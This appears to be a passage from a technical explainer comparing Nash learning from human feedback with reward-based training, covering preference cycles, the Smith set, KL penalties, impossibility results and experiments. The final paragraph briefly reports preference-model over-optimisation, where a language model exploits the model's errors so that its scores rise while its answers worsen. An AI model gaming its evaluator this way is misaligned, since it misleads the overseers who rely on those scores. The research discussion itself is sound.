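A cycle alone is not enough to produce a mix. The table gives the preferences in Liu and colleagues' earlier example of a cycle with a winner. Each entry is the share of people who prefer the response in the row to the one in the column:

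| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | – | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| y₂ | 49% | – | 51% | 48% |
| y₃ | 54% | 49% | – | 49% |
| y₄ | 53% | 52% | 51% | – |

Since y₄ beats the three responses in the cycle, the equilibrium is always to answer y₄. If we remove y₄, the rule for three responses gives shares of one-sixth, two-thirds and one-sixth.

### Which responses can share the probability?

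When there is no Condorcet winner, Theorem 3.6 limits the equilibrium mix to the Smith set, whose members beat every response outside it. Suppose a mix puts some probability outside this set. If all of its probability is outside, any member of the Smith set beats it. Otherwise, scaling up the part inside the set so that its probabilities add up to 1 gives a new mix. The new mix ties with the inside part of the old one and beats the outside part, so it beats the old mix. In both cases the old mix can be beaten, so it is not an equilibrium.

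Some members of the Smith set may still get no probability. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which every majority is two-thirds. Three labelers with these rankings produce it:

| Labeler | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | y₄ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ |
| 2 | y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₄ ≻ y₁ |
| 3 | y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₄ |

A cycle runs from y₁ to y₂, y₃, y₄ and back to y₁, so all four are in the Smith set. The only equilibrium gives probability one-third each to y₁, y₂ and y₃. Against this mix, y₄ wins with probability (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3)/3, or 44%, so the equilibrium gives it zero probability, even though labeler 1 ranks it first.

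Both theorems hold for many other payoffs. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the preference probability t with a function Ψ(t). If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium always stays inside the Smith set exactly when two conditions hold: Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2. The log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), meet both conditions.

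The condition matters in practice because a learned preference model is itself an imperfect function of the true preferences. Its estimates for "y over y′" and "y′ over y" should add up to 1, but Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

The developer's choice of payoff can still change the shares within the Smith set. In the cycle with majorities of 51%, 60% and 70%, a log-odds payoff gives shares of 31%, 66% and 3%, almost the same as before. A payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers also keeps the equilibrium inside the Smith set, but it gives each response a one-third share.

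### Does the mix preserve minority preferences?

Liu and colleagues combine Theorem 3.1 with their result that a long list of responses is unlikely to have a Condorcet winner. For such a list, Nash learning will almost certainly produce a mix of responses, while reward-based training, if carried to its limit, tends to settle on one. They conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without an extra term in the training objective to encourage variety.

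The mathematics supports the first part of this argument, but the mix does not preserve a minority. Labelers who share one set of Luce weights disagree only by chance, so no minority among them has lasting tastes of its own.

Take three responses with weights 3, 2 and 1, and suppose a panel of three happens to form a cycle. Each majority is then two to one, so the equilibrium gives each response one-third. A new panel of three would have a Condorcet winner 96.7% of the time, and training on its majorities would produce a single response. The mix also serves the population poorly. If we compare it with always answering y₁, a new labeler would prefer the mix's response only

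(1/2 + 2/5 + 1/4)/3 = 38%

of the time, counting identical responses as a tie.

With longer lists, a new panel would usually produce a mix too, but the shares would depend on that panel's own draws. With 100 responses of equal weight, each response's share in the second panel's mix is 1% on average, whichever responses had the largest shares in the first panel's mix.

Munos and his co-authors define the ideal preference model by the choices of a randomly drawn person, so its output is the population preference. Under a Luce model with one heaviest response, that response is the population's Condorcet winner, and Nash learning selects it alone. Liu and colleagues themselves prove in Theorem 3.4 that Nash learning and reward-based training choose the same single response when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The mixing they predict therefore requires a preference model that reproduces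 the chance majorities of a small panel, and it would disappear if the model learned the population's preferences accurately.

The claim is more convincing when the population contains groups with different tastes. In the earlier mixture of three groups, whose majorities formed a cycle, the equilibrium gives each group's favourite response a probability of one-third, and more labelers would only make this result more reliable. A reward fitted to the whole population would score the three responses equally, so small errors in the data could determine which one training selects.

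Even then, the shares need not follow the sizes of the groups. Munos and colleagues describe three groups that each have one firm preference and are evenly split on the other two pairs. When the groups are equally large, each response gets one-third. Their formula also covers unequal groups, and if the first group is ten percentage points smaller, with the difference shared between the other two, it gives:

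| Group | Size | Firm preference | Equilibrium share of the response it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | y₂ over y₁ | 38.3% |
| 2 | 38.3% | y₁ over y₃ | 38.3% |
| 3 | 38.3% | y₃ over y₂ | 23.3% |

The response favoured by the smallest group gets a larger share than the one favoured by the much larger group 3. This is because, under the rule for three responses, the share of y₃ depends on the margin between y₁ and y₂, which shrinks when group 1 does.

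Munos and his co-authors present the example as evidence that the equilibrium fits diverse preferences better than a reward does. They have a point about stability, because when the groups are nearly equal, small changes in their sizes can switch the highest-reward response from y₁ to y₂ but change the equilibrium shares only slightly.

Nash learning does not protect a minority from a united majority. If 51% of people rank y₁ first and the other 49% rank it last, y₁ is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. Nash learning mixes responses when the majorities conflict with one another, and a large, dissatisfied minority alone does not cause that.

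### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

Both kinds of training usually include a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. This penalty also preserves variety, but Liu and colleagues let it shrink to zero in their analysis.

Write π and π′ for the two players' models and μ for the starting model. Munos and his co-authors give the first player the payoff

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

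Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove this game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive τ. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same payoff to train image generators.

At the equilibrium, the probability of each response is proportional to

μ(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

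Every response that the starting model could produce therefore keeps some probability, even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose there are only two responses, 60% of people prefer the first, and the starting model gives both equal probability. After training, the first response is e^(0.1/τ) times as likely as the second. The second response's probability is then 27% with τ = 0.1 and about 0.005% with τ = 0.01.

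The penalty can also change the shares in a cycle considerably. For majorities of 51%, 60% and 70%, equal starting probabilities and τ = 0.1, the shares are about 19%, 48% and 32%, so y₃ gets ten times its share without the penalty. Reward-based training with a penalty also leaves some probability on every response that the starting model could produce, so the contrast between a mix and a single response is sharpest in the limit that Liu and colleagues study.

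The penalty also makes the equilibrium easier to reach. A language model that always learned the best reply to its current responses would cycle forever from y₁ to y₃ to y₂ and back to y₁. To avoid this, Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and his co-authors, compares the current model's responses with those of a blend of the current and starting models. After T steps, the divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

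This guarantee assumes a simplified setting where the algorithm can adjust each response's probability directly. It also becomes useless as τ approaches zero, the case where the theorems about mixing apply. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a more realistic setting and proves that a simple form of self-play converges, but also finds a possible limit on its stability.

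### Could another payoff match people's preferences exactly?

A more ambitious goal is to give each response a probability that reflects its support. For preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, Shi and colleagues use a target from earlier work by Jiancong Xiao and co-authors, in which each response's probability is its weight divided by the total weight. This is also the chance that a Luce labeler ranks it first. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the target probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, whereas the ordinary Nash game gives y₁ a probability of 1.

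Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff cannot fix this in general. They assume that the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function f of the ratio between their target shares, since pairwise preferences reveal only this ratio. The payoff for two identical responses is a constant C. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on the number of possible responses, n. Under these conditions, no payoff makes every possible target the unique equilibrium of its game.

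Their proof starts from the fact that, if the target p₁, …, pₙ is the only equilibrium, every reply to it must give the same result:

Σ pᵢ f(pᵢ/pⱼ) + C pⱼ = t for every j, summing over all i other than j.

They then move a small amount of probability from one response to another and compare how two of these equations change. The changes must match for every target, which leaves only functions of the form

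f(u) = a log u + b + c/u.

Putting this back into the equation, the terms that depend on j are

−a log pⱼ + (C − b + c(n − 1)) pⱼ.

These can be the same for every j and every target only if a = 0 and C = b − c(n − 1). Since C cannot depend on n, c must also be zero. Every payoff is then the same number, so every mix is an equilibrium, not just the target.

If C may depend on n, then f(u) = −1/u with C = n − 1 is a solution. But a developer would need to know how many responses the language model could give, and that number is enormous and usually unknown.

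The result applies to games without a penalty or a bonus for variety. Suppose the payoff is the log-odds and each player also receives a bonus equal to the entropy of their mix, which measures how evenly the mix spreads its probability. Each player then maximises average reward plus entropy, and the solution matches the target exactly, giving each response a probability proportional to its Luce weight, e^r. Xiao and co-authors had already achieved the same match with a modified form of reward-based training, so a game is not needed.

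### Experiments

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests the difference on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with one prompt asking for a favourite colour. For each test, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population. When the population was divided equally among the three rotations of the ranking red, green, blue, a Nash-type method gave each colour about 33% of the time, while reward-based training always gave green.

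They also used the five rankings from the earlier example of a Bradley-Terry fit, in which three people prefer blue to red but red has the best average rank. Reward-based training chose red almost every time, and the Nash-type method chose blue. When they removed green, which nobody ranked first, reward-based training switched to blue and the Nash-type method still chose it. These results confirm that the methods behave as the theory predicts when there are three possible answers and the preferences are known, but they do not show how often such preferences occur.

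Munos and his co-authors compared the methods on a more realistic task, summarising text, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. It preferred the best Nash-trained model to the reward-trained one 59.8% of the time. But only five of the twelve versions trained with preference models beat the reward-trained model, and one lost to it 85% of the time. The researchers say that a fair comparison is difficult, because the result also depends on the quality of the learned reward and preference models, and that they did not set out to show that either method is better.

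The results contain a small cycle. The reward-trained model beat plain self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat a version that averaged past models 51.2% of the time, and that version beat the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time. Margins this narrow could easily be noise. The best Nash-trained model beat all thirteen others, so it alone would be the equilibrium of a Nash game with these models as the responses.

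Later work has extended the approach, but practical limits remain. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trains its language models with three rounds of self-play, which may be too few to bring them close to an equilibrium. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) warns that preference models, like reward models, can still be over-optimised. A language model learns to exploit their errors, and its measured results improve while its responses get worse. An experiment to show that an advantage comes from handling cycles would need prompts on which majority preferences are known to form a cycle, and a separate group of people to judge the results.
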